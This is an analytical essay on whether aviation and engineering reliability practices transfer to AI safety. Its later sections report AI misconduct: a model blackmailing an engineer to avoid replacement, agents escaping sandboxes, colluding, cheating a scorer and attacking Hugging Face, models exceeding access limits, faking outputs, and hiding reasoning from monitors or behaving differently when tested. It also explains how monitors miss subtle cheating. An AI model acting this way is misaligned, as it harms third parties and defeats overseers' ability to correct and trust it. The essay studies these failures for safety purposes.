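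Concorde's small fleet made too few flights to show that the aircraft was as safe as a 737. It carried passengers for 24 years without a death and seemed to be among the safest airliners. In July 2000 a tyre burst on take-off from Paris, debris ruptured a fuel tank, and the crash killed 113 people. The whole fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so this one accident took Concorde's fatal accident rate from zero to one of the highest of any jet airliner. There had been earlier warnings, including burst tyres that damaged a fuel tank at Washington in 1979.

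In *Rational Accidents*, Downer applies the argument to other technologies that must not fail, including nuclear reactors, and concludes that people should doubt claims that they are as reliable as airliners. The world's 440 or so power reactors would need about 260 years to accumulate a billion hours of operation, and they are not all of one design. Engineers must therefore rely on calculations for a level of safety that airlines can check against their accident records, though this doesn't show that reactors are unsafe.

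AI differs from both because its developers gain experience very quickly, but that experience also goes out of date quickly. A popular model can handle millions of requests in a day, so faults that appear once in 10,000 responses soon come to light. According to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), an airliner took four to five years from the decision to build it to certification, about a year longer than two decades earlier, mainly because of extra rules and testing. Amodei says that in four years, no longer than it took to develop one airliner, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

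Some experience carries over, because developers train successive models in similar ways and can reuse their tests and monitoring. The two sides dispute how much. If Downer is right, a developer that replaces its best model every few months does not know the odds of very rare failures, so it cannot justify claiming that the model is as reliable as an airliner, however many people used the last one without harm. To learn more about those odds, it would have to keep the same design for longer, and a company racing its competitors has strong reasons not to.

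The argument is also a problem for Amodei's plan to copy the FAA. Downer thinks regulators could never fully write down the judgements that made aircraft safe. They could demand closer scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but they could not define "light modification" perfectly. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a version of an old aircraft, and the FAA certified it. An AI regulator would have to decide whether each update was a light modification, with no old, well-understood model for comparison. Mandatory tests might still catch known dangers, which is most of what Amodei asked for in June.

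Even a stable design needs people to keep up safe working habits. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but Downer thought the failure more ominous than an obscure one would have been, since securing bolts is about the easiest part of making an aircraft reliable.

### Which technologies get into the comparison

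People who compare AI with older inventions choose which inventions to mention. In a public debate in 2023, LeCun listed past warnings that had proved unfounded: Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and some people believed that passengers could not breathe on a train moving at 50 kilometres an hour.

This argument suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain. Suppose people warned about 100 new technologies, and 20 of those technologies proved so dangerous that everyone abandoned them. Someone who looks only at the technologies still in use will find 80 warnings, all of them false alarms, even though 20% of the original warnings were right.

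Lists of foolish fears about technology leave out the fear of passenger airships, which would have been justified. The British airship R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, and Britain gave up building airships. The Hindenburg burned in 1937 and killed 36, which ended airship travel almost everywhere. Anyone who had said in 1925 that airships were too dangerous for regular passenger travel would have been right.

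A technology can also stay in use without being safe. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but societies keep cars because they value what cars do. High-pressure steam stayed in use even though Watt was right that it was dangerous.

The bias works in the other direction too. People who favour caution remember Chernobyl and the Comet. They rarely mention the many machines whose makers fixed a few early faults without hurting anybody, because historians have little to write about when an ordinary product works.

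The historical record also cannot include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write about it. The absence of such a case is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. It is still some evidence, because technologies that often came close to destroying humanity would probably have caused enormous disasters that people survived. Nuclear weapons have left a record of false alarms and narrow escapes, which is one reason people disagree about whether humanity has handled them well.

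A critic can correct for these biases by listing failures along with successes, but must still decide what belongs on the list. Aviation's safety record varies by sector and period. Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor* cites Indian government auditors who counted 187 accidents in the Indian Air Force between April 1991 and March 1997, in which it lost 147 aircraft and 63 pilots. Military pilots do more demanding flying and accept more danger than airline pilots do. An AI company that says it will follow aviation needs to specify which part of aviation and which decade for the claim to mean much.

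If Anyone Builds It objects to the choice of comparison for a different reason. Amodei had told Congress that AI models would soon be like cars or aeroplanes, useful but lethal if badly designed. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "disingenuous", given how high he puts the chance of a civilisational catastrophe. Amodei could reply that he meant near-future models, and his June essay does reserve the nuclear comparison for later ones. That reply works only if people can tell when the later stage has begun, and Amodei thinks it may come relatively soon.

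### What a comparison can establish

Critics often dismiss comparisons between AI and nuclear technology because the two are so different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and lists the main objections. AI is useful throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

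Hatz accepts these differences but thinks they matter less than critics suppose. Many of the works use nuclear history in ways that do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe rivalry between states more precisely, some draw warnings from failed policies, and some use old proposals to make bold ideas respectable. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, but governments had seriously discussed it. Hatz also points out that finding a difference can be useful, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

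Her defence is convincing for concepts and warnings. It is weaker for bold ideas, since the fact that statesmen once discussed a plan is no evidence that it would work. She also chose her 43 works from those that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, which leaves out any author who studied the comparison and found nothing useful in it. This is survivorship bias again, although it does little harm to a review meant to describe how people use the comparison.

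The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its security. He rejected the idea that developers could leave AI safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI. Even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, he argued, ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have very little time left for safety. The comparison is useful because it rests on a specific mechanism, the leaking of ideas, and researchers can check whether the same thing happens in AI. Stolen model weights would make the problem worse, since a rival could then run the leader's model without building one.

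Hatz also reviews Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which spending more on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A steamboat owner could similarly raise the risk by fitting a better valve and then running the boiler at a higher pressure.

A single case can refute a general claim. Fermi's reactor disproves the claim that nobody can design safeguards for a new and dangerous machine before switching it on. The Comet disproves the claim that a thorough test programme is enough to ensure safety, and the 737 MAX the claim that an industry with long experience will stop after its first warning. None of these cases shows what usually happens, let alone what will happen with AI.

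Comparisons can also help identify what allowed engineers to make earlier machines safer. Fermi had a theory that let him extrapolate from small piles to a large one. The Comet's investigators could recover wreckage and test another Comet in a water tank, and airlines had decades of flights in similar aircraft. Only evidence about AI can show whether its developers have anything equivalent. Developers also can't estimate an AI model's odds of failure from those of another machine. The Comet's odds depended on the stress in the metal around its openings, a cause of failure that AI models don't share.

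## Whether AI meets the conditions that reliable engineering depends on

Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI who later became its head of mission alignment, thought AI developers could borrow most of what they needed from other engineers. In March 2021 he wrote that "we'll get there" if the field adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions. He wanted developers to identify and rank hazards and make the analysis easy for others to follow. He thought people worried about an AI catastrophe were making a very stupid mistake by rejecting such practices.

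The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected these remarks in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*. By December 2022 Achiam also wanted a written specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages listing specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use. In 2023 he said developers would have to work out, for example, how to keep an AI from making ruinous financial decisions and how to limit the resources it could spend on its own retraining. He took the risk of catastrophe seriously but thought a sudden leap in AI's abilities extremely unlikely.

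Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that could do things like found and run a company by itself. From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He didn't do that work himself and doesn't claim to be an expert in it.

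Byrnes partly agrees with Achiam. He considers these engineers' practices the bare minimum for AGI, which will have to behave well the first time it gets a chance to take power permanently. But he thinks nobody knows how to apply them to AGI yet, and he expects long specifications to be a waste of time. Mowshowitz also considers ordinary safety practices necessary but not sufficient, though he thinks they might reveal problems that make a company stop.

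Byrnes set out what the practices require, so it is possible to check how far today's AI systems meet each condition.

### A known purpose

Byrnes's colleagues knew what each part had to do. A sensor had to produce a measurement every so many milliseconds, within a stated noise limit. Byrnes contrasts this with an AGI that does what Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have written a specification for running a cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of that business yet. Such an AGI would be valuable because its owners could not tell it in advance what to do.

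Today's models fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's nearest thing to a specification is its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document contains a small number of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, and a larger number of defaults that users and developers can change. A model should refuse to help build a bomb no matter what the user says, but it should generally make fun of a user who asks it to, despite a default against abuse. The Model Spec has nothing like Achiam's error tolerances, which would state how often a model may break a rule.

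OpenAI usually aims for its Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of what its models do now, so much of the target changes along with its models and products. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and another followed in October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the October version around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wanted models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style.

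Anthropic relies even more on judgement. It wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for the model to read, and in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) it defends explaining its reasons at length instead of only giving orders. Byrnes had guessed that a useful specification for AGI would describe the AGI's motivation or disposition, and Anthropic's document fits that description better than Achiam's. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's document is still mainly a set of principles and rules for action.

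Writing down a purpose does not ensure that a model follows it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering every part of the Model Spec that applies to text. An automated grader judged that GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the cases by importance. Some failures would be harmless, as in a test where the developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku and the user asks for three. But the prompts were also simple, everyday requests that did not try to trick the models, so the scores may overstate how well the models comply.

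A developer can also accidentally train a model to depart from the developer's own specification. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that a reward OpenAI had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, contributed to the flattery.

### A known environment

Engineers also need to know the conditions a machine will work in, such as temperature, vibration and load, and whether anyone will try to sabotage it. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't list all the situations customers will use it in. The company does know that some customers will attack the model, and Byrnes notes that after years of work nobody has made a language model that resists every jailbreak.

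AI adds a difficulty that sensors don't have, because a model can mistake the real world for a simulation. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task. The malware stayed there for less than an hour. This arguably broke one of the few absolute prohibitions in Claude's constitution, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, said he would not claim that Claude follows the constitution 100% of the time.

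OpenAI's October revision addresses this kind of mistake with a sensible rule. The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. If it follows the rule, its behaviour depends less on guessing its environment correctly.

Developers can meet this condition better by giving AI a narrower job. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested using very capable AI only in closed settings, for instance to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. That would mean fewer surprises, but customers are paying for agents that can work almost anywhere.

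### Predictions that a test could refute

Byrnes says good engineers design their tests to produce measurements they can compare with their predictions, as well as a pass or a fail, because a mismatch can reveal a problem nobody thought of. A bridge designer, for example, can calculate from the strength and dimensions of the steel how far the deck will sag under a loaded lorry. If the calculation gives 12 millimetres and the real deck sags by 20, the bridge has passed in the sense that it is still standing, but the designer has learned that the calculation leaves something out.

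AI developers know the parts of a model perfectly, since they can read every weight, but they can't calculate from the weights whether the model will respect a restriction. Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, have begun to trace how models reach their answers. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, so the researchers could not have learned about these steps by asking it.

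The team's method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it was tried on, and a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work. It also explained an answer the model had already given, whereas engineers rely on calculations that describe how a machine will behave in conditions where it has not yet operated.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the study of how performance improves with computing power. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict GPT-4's final error rate on text. The finished model's results could have proved this prediction wrong. But the prediction concerned how well the model guesses the next piece of text, which is little help in judging whether an agent will upload malware. For most behaviour that matters to safety, developers have many test results but no calculation to compare them with. GPT-5.4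 Thinking's score of 87%, for example, did not contradict any theory, because none had predicted a different score.

### A full-scale trial

Even after all this work, engineers don't normally trust a machine until it has passed a realistic trial at full scale. The Parker Solar Probe was an exception because nobody could rehearse a flight through the Sun's atmosphere. On the ground, the engineers exposed the part that Byrnes's colleagues built to heat and radiation, and it then worked the first time in flight. They understood the part well enough to infer from the tests how it would behave in conditions they couldn't reproduce.

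Developers can give today's models something close to a full-scale trial by letting staff use them for real work before release. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview revealed problems that its 24-hour review had missed, but it also exposed the company to the behaviour it was looking for. Byrnes argues that a safe full-scale trial of AGI is impossible, because a realistic one would have to give the AGI a real opportunity to take power. If so, developers would have to do without a full-scale trial, as the probe's engineers did, but they would lack the understanding that those engineers relied on.

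### An organisation able to do the work

All of this depends on people who check their work when nobody is watching, and on managers who investigate near misses as well as accidents. Byrnes thinks existing AI companies lack the capability, the culture, the time and generally even the desire to work this way. He offers little evidence that they lack the desire, and that claim seems too harsh. OpenAI paused access to a model and built new tests after the model got around restrictions, and Anthropic has given outside evaluators desks in its offices.

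Time is a more serious problem. A reader of Byrnes's post who had worked on large computer systems said that once a system reaches about 99.9% on a measure such as availability, each further improvement demands far more of the company than the last, including giving up features and making changes more slowly. A company that replaces its best model every few months is unlikely to make those sacrifices voluntarily.

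Procedures borrowed from other fields can also do harm. A commenter on *High reliability orgs and AI companies* expects most lessons from aviation and medicine not to transfer, because checklists work in fields that people already understand well. The commenter warns of "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to breaking a rule because nothing has gone wrong so far. A burdensome rule that doesn't fit the work encourages this, and staff who learn to ignore one rule may ignore useful ones too.

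### Specifying only what must not happen

One objection to Byrnes is that he makes the job too hard, because the owner of an AGI that runs a company only needs to specify what it must never do, not how to run the company. The law already prohibits many things, and people still manage to start businesses.

Another reader pointed to STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), a method developed by Nancy Leveson, the safety specialist who wrote about boilers. Analysts begin with unacceptable losses and then look for hazards, which STPA defines as system states that could lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. For example, if lightning must not strike a machine, "outdoors during a thunderstorm" is a hazard, and the designers have to keep the machine out of that state. They don't need to describe everything else the machine does.

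The analysts next map who or what controls each part of the system, including people, teams and software. For each order a controller can give, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it would cause harm, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for reasons each of these might happen.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research, a situation for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case. Mylius chose one hazard from a list of 18 (the agent sending confidential data outside the company) and traced four unsafe actions back to possible causes.

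Some of the causes were technical, such as a reset that fails without anyone checking it. Others were human or organisational. The agent might talk a reviewer into approving suspicious work. Staff might notice a leak but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants its research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist. That last case involves no broken component, so a search for faulty parts would miss it.

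Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured search may miss. At the time, the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mentioned expert workshops and internal discussions but described no systematic way of looking for hazards. The evidence is still thin because Mylius studied a hypothetical deployment and didn't compare the results with those of another team using a different method. STPA is also qualitative, so it doesn't estimate the probability of failure. Mylius recommends that a company assign one or two people to try it on a real system and record the resources it takes. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

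Byrnes answered the general objection in his original post, though not the reader's point about STPA. He thinks nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably obey even "don't break the law", and that a list of prohibitions wouldn't solve this problem. He argues that if developers want the AGI to follow the letter of the list, a clever one will find loopholes however long the list is. If they want it to follow the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would be enough.

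This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a longer list to produce obedience, but it leaves out another use of the list, which is helping people decide what they want. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make the choices.

The reply also doesn't fully answer STPA, because many of the safeguards it produces don't require the AI to obey. The company in Mylius's example could give its security team the power to shut the agent down. Another of Byrnes's readers proposed a separate switch to cut the power to a data centre, and engineers could make that switch very dependable without understanding the AI inside. These safeguards work as long as the AI can't get round them or persuade the people in charge of them. They suit an agent with a limited job better than the AI that Byrnes imagines founding a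 company, which would need money, staff and internet access.

### Reliability and robustness

Some readers thought Byrnes should have set a more modest goal. One suggested that engineers could aim for language models whose individual responses resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time, and then use those models as dependable parts of a larger system.

Byrnes replied by distinguishing reliability from robustness. A reliable system works consistently in the conditions its makers know about, while a robust one keeps working when the conditions change. He imagined a car that performs correctly 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track. In cold rain the figure might be 10% or zero, and more indoor laps would not reveal this. He thinks developers can make language models very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but that they are much less robust.

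OpenAI gives one reason why this happens. A model can produce the right outputs in training for reasons its developers did not intend, and those reasons may lead it to behave differently in a new situation. Suppose a model learns to leave confidential files alone because every such file in training had "confidential" in its name. It would score perfectly in tests on similar files, but then open a confidential payroll file called "March". More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident without revealing the problem.

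A developer can respond by testing in more varied conditions or by limiting use to the conditions it has tested. Byrnes's case is strongest for conditions the developer can neither reproduce nor avoid, because there it needs to understand why the model behaves as it does. The reader's modest goal is still worth pursuing, because companies already use these models in many settings where the conditions are fairly familiar and failures cause harm.

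### Safeguards that fail together

When engineers can't make a single part reliable enough, they often add others to back it up. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards against dangerous requests: the model refuses them, a filter blocks harmful answers, and a monitor stops whatever gets past both. Each misses 1 case in 100. If the misses are independent, out of a million dangerous requests, the model fails to refuse 10,000, the filter misses 100 of those, and the monitor misses one.

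Now suppose all three safeguards miss dangerous requests in a certain rare language, and 1 request in 1,000 is in that language. Out of a million dangerous requests, 1,000 get through because of this shared flaw and about one more gets through by chance. The overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the company believed. Making each safeguard ten times better at everything else would barely change it.

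The flaw is hard to see if the company tests the safeguards separately, since each would miss about 1.1% of cases instead of 1%. Testing them together makes it much easier to see. In 10,000 dangerous requests, independent safeguards would almost certainly never all fail at once, but safeguards with the shared flaw would do so about ten times. This works only if the test includes the rare language about as often as real use does.

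One reader of Byrnes's post hoped that redundancy could make up for imperfect alignment. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre were aligned, the reader argued, they could keep the rest in check, as good institutions do with unreliable people. The comparison is weaker when the AIs are copies of one model, because a situation that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. In Mylius's example, an imaginary company monitors an agent with a second copy of that agent. Because the two might collude, the company also uses a weaker model that it trusts more, and a human auditor.

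Using different kinds of safeguard helps, but they can still share an assumption. Fermi's emergency rods and the liquid solution his team kept ready above the pile all relied on cadmium to absorb neutrons, and physicists had measured how well it does so. AI developers can count how often their safeguards fail together in tests, but they lack comparable knowledge that they could use to find a shared flaw the tests miss.

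## Whether failures in weaker systems prepare developers for stronger ones

A flaw that testing misses may still show up in use, and supporters of iterative deployment rely on this happening while AI systems are weak. For this to work, failures have to come early and stay small, developers have to notice them, and the lessons have to apply to the next system, which will be stronger and may fail in different ways.

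Most of the evidence comes from 2026, a year that some safety researchers began in an unusually hopeful mood.

### Smooth progress and early failures

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He thought alignment had turned out to be much easier than people expected, since developers could fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He did not expect any new model to bring a sudden, decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress up to then had been extremely smooth.

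Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, also said that developers could strengthen safeguards step by step as models improved. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% after finding current models more aligned than he had expected.

Researchers can also produce failures on purpose, by trying to make a real model misbehave in an artificial setting, and then see which remedies work. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, values such models, called "model organisms" because researchers study them much as biologists study fruit flies.

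Developers have fixed some early failures, or at least made them much rarer in tests. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it. In 84% of test runs, the model threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible for the replacement (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*). Anthropic later attributed the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival, and says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

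Other figures have improved too. OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming about thirtyfold, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?* *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives a total failure rate on one measure of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for the final version of Claude Mythos Preview. In a harder test of destructive behaviour, the rate fell from 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 18–25% for Mythos Preview, which is still high.

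New faults have appeared as old ones became less common. Anthropic's follow-up to its blackmail research reported substantial progress on the original tests but described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. Leike himself said developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models were not yet really superhuman.

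There have been plenty of minor failures early on, but these warnings did not prevent the most serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before that one became public.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran the agents without the full safeguards that protect its public products, and intended each one to work alone in a sandbox. The agents found ways to contact one another and reach the internet, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also gave access to three investigators from METR and Redwood Research,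 who published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The test was partly to blame, because some of its problems may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed. On 8 July, an agent set up a message board after concluding that it could not solve its problem legitimately. Within four hours, the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every problem in the test, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

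The agents then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they had read a paper describing the test and expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Some deliberately ended their own runs to find out how the scorer worked, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so for the same reason. This work gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had got the answer.

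About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

The failure was small in that nobody was hurt and, OpenAI says, its customers' data was not affected. It was more serious as a sign of what agents will attempt. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating involved a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with those cases, this one felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, which she imagined beginning with a takeover of the AI company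 itself. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no more misaligned swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In lectures in November 2026, Christiano said the attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. If he is right, the damage stayed small largely because the agents were only trying to get a good score, and developers can't rely on future agents having such a limited goal.

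Garriga-Alonso's argument still holds after this incident, since people did get another chance. But he had also relied on smooth progress, and Cotra was surprised by how far the agents had come in six months. Even if a model's abilities grow smoothly, the harm it does may jump, because a group of agents might suddenly manage something that none of them could do alone.

### How long it took to notice

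The first message between agents dates from 12 May, during an earlier training run. A team at OpenAI saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security problem in early July did not appreciate their significance. After heavy use by the agents knocked out a service, those leaders rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. The company then restarted its tests.

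OpenAI did not investigate until 19 July, 68 days after the first message, when a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials. Hugging Face had announced a break-in three days earlier. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

OpenAI had monitors that could have raised the alarm sooner. They check the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the company had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But it had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the result is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitors would catch something unfamiliar.

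Even after the discovery, it was hard to establish what had happened. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the week from 7 to 13 July and excluded the root causes of the agents' behaviour. The investigators had far too many transcripts to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself carried out roughly 5% of the activity. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said its analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators did not catch the model lying but were not confident that they would have caught it if it had lied.

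They also found that the agents had faked the output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. These were crude attempts to fool the automatic scorer, and the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Cotra worries that later agents could use the same techniques to deceive human investigators, and that there might then be no equally clear warning. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an online discussion of the findings, adds that agents might divide the work so that no single transcript looks incriminating.

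Anthropic took even longer to find its failures. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Anthropic began the review that uncovered its models' unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic acknowledged that the earliest cases dated from April. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic notice the problem.

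The review still missed a milder kind of misbehaviour, which the company described on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms on real websites, reached data without the required payment or authorisation, and evaded limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier cases. In most of these incidents, the model kept trying to finish a task when it should have stopped.

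In one case that did not fit that pattern, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while practising on randomly chosen web pages. It seems to have been producing sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone, and the police system marked the tip as spam. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

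In August, Anthropic had searched recent transcripts for models escaping from their test environments. That search may have missed the tip because a model can fill in an ordinary web form without escaping. A developer looking for a repeat of its last failure can easily overlook a different kind of failure.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity. The company is also training models to report broken or impossible tasks and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

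Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. It built tools to detect and block the behaviour it had found, and these stopped every reported case, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This check was necessary but easy, since Anthropic already knew what the tools had to stop. The company is also removing or repairing training exercises that had rewarded models for working around restrictions.

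Some of these lessons should last longer than others. A rule about who can stop a test applies to any model, but a repaired sandbox may not contain a stronger model. Changes to training matter most in the long run because they are meant to alter what the next model tries to do, but it is hard to tell whether they have worked.

### Cheating that gets subtler

Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, increasingly by cheating, lying and even manipulating people. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead. He thinks developers can't yet rely on any of the available fixes.

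Suppose, for example, that a model earns 1 point for passing a task and loses 1 point if a monitor catches it cheating. Working honestly, it passes 30% of the time and averages 0.3 points. If it cheats, it passes unless the monitor catches it. The monitor catches a crude cheat nine times in ten, so crude cheating averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points. It catches a subtle cheat only one time in ten, so subtle cheating averages 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 points. Training therefore removes the crude cheat and strengthens the subtle one, while the developer sees the number of detected cheats fall.

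In this example, honest work earns more reward on average than subtle cheating only if the monitor catches more than 35% of subtle cheats. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, and the monitor has to catch more than half. Giving half a point for an honest report that the task is impossible lowers that threshold to a little more than a quarter, so OpenAI's decision to reward models for such reports makes sense on these figures.

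*Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 65,000 artificial conversations. Models trained with accurate lie detectors became overwhelmingly honest, but more than 80% of responses from those trained with poor detectors were deceptive. Penalties are therefore useful if detection is good enough, but developers will find that harder to judge as models get better at hiding what they do.

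OpenAI is trying a different approach it calls "confessions". It rewards a model for completing a task and, separately, for telling the truth about how it did so. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, the confessions have been overwhelmingly truthful in tests, even when the model had broken the rules. Confessions might help developers learn from failures that monitoring missed. They would be less useful if a model learned that confessing honestly led people to take away its rewards in later training.

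### When a model recognises a test

Developers learn from tests only if models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of its tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 5%. If the next model behaves the same way but recognises 95% of its tests, the measured rate will be 0.5%. The developer will record a tenfold improvement, although behaviour outside the tests has not changed.

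This could explain some of the measured reduction in scheming. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a large reduction from such training, but also notes that more capable models tend to be more aware of their situation. The improvement may be real, but a developer can't infer it directly from the test results.

Monitoring has a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can fill its chain of thought with unrelated remarks and still answer a question correctly. Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, says the model hides much of its thinking in some tests, including tests of whether it will take destructive actions under pressure. He says it does this most when it has been told about the monitoring, and the trend deeply worries him.

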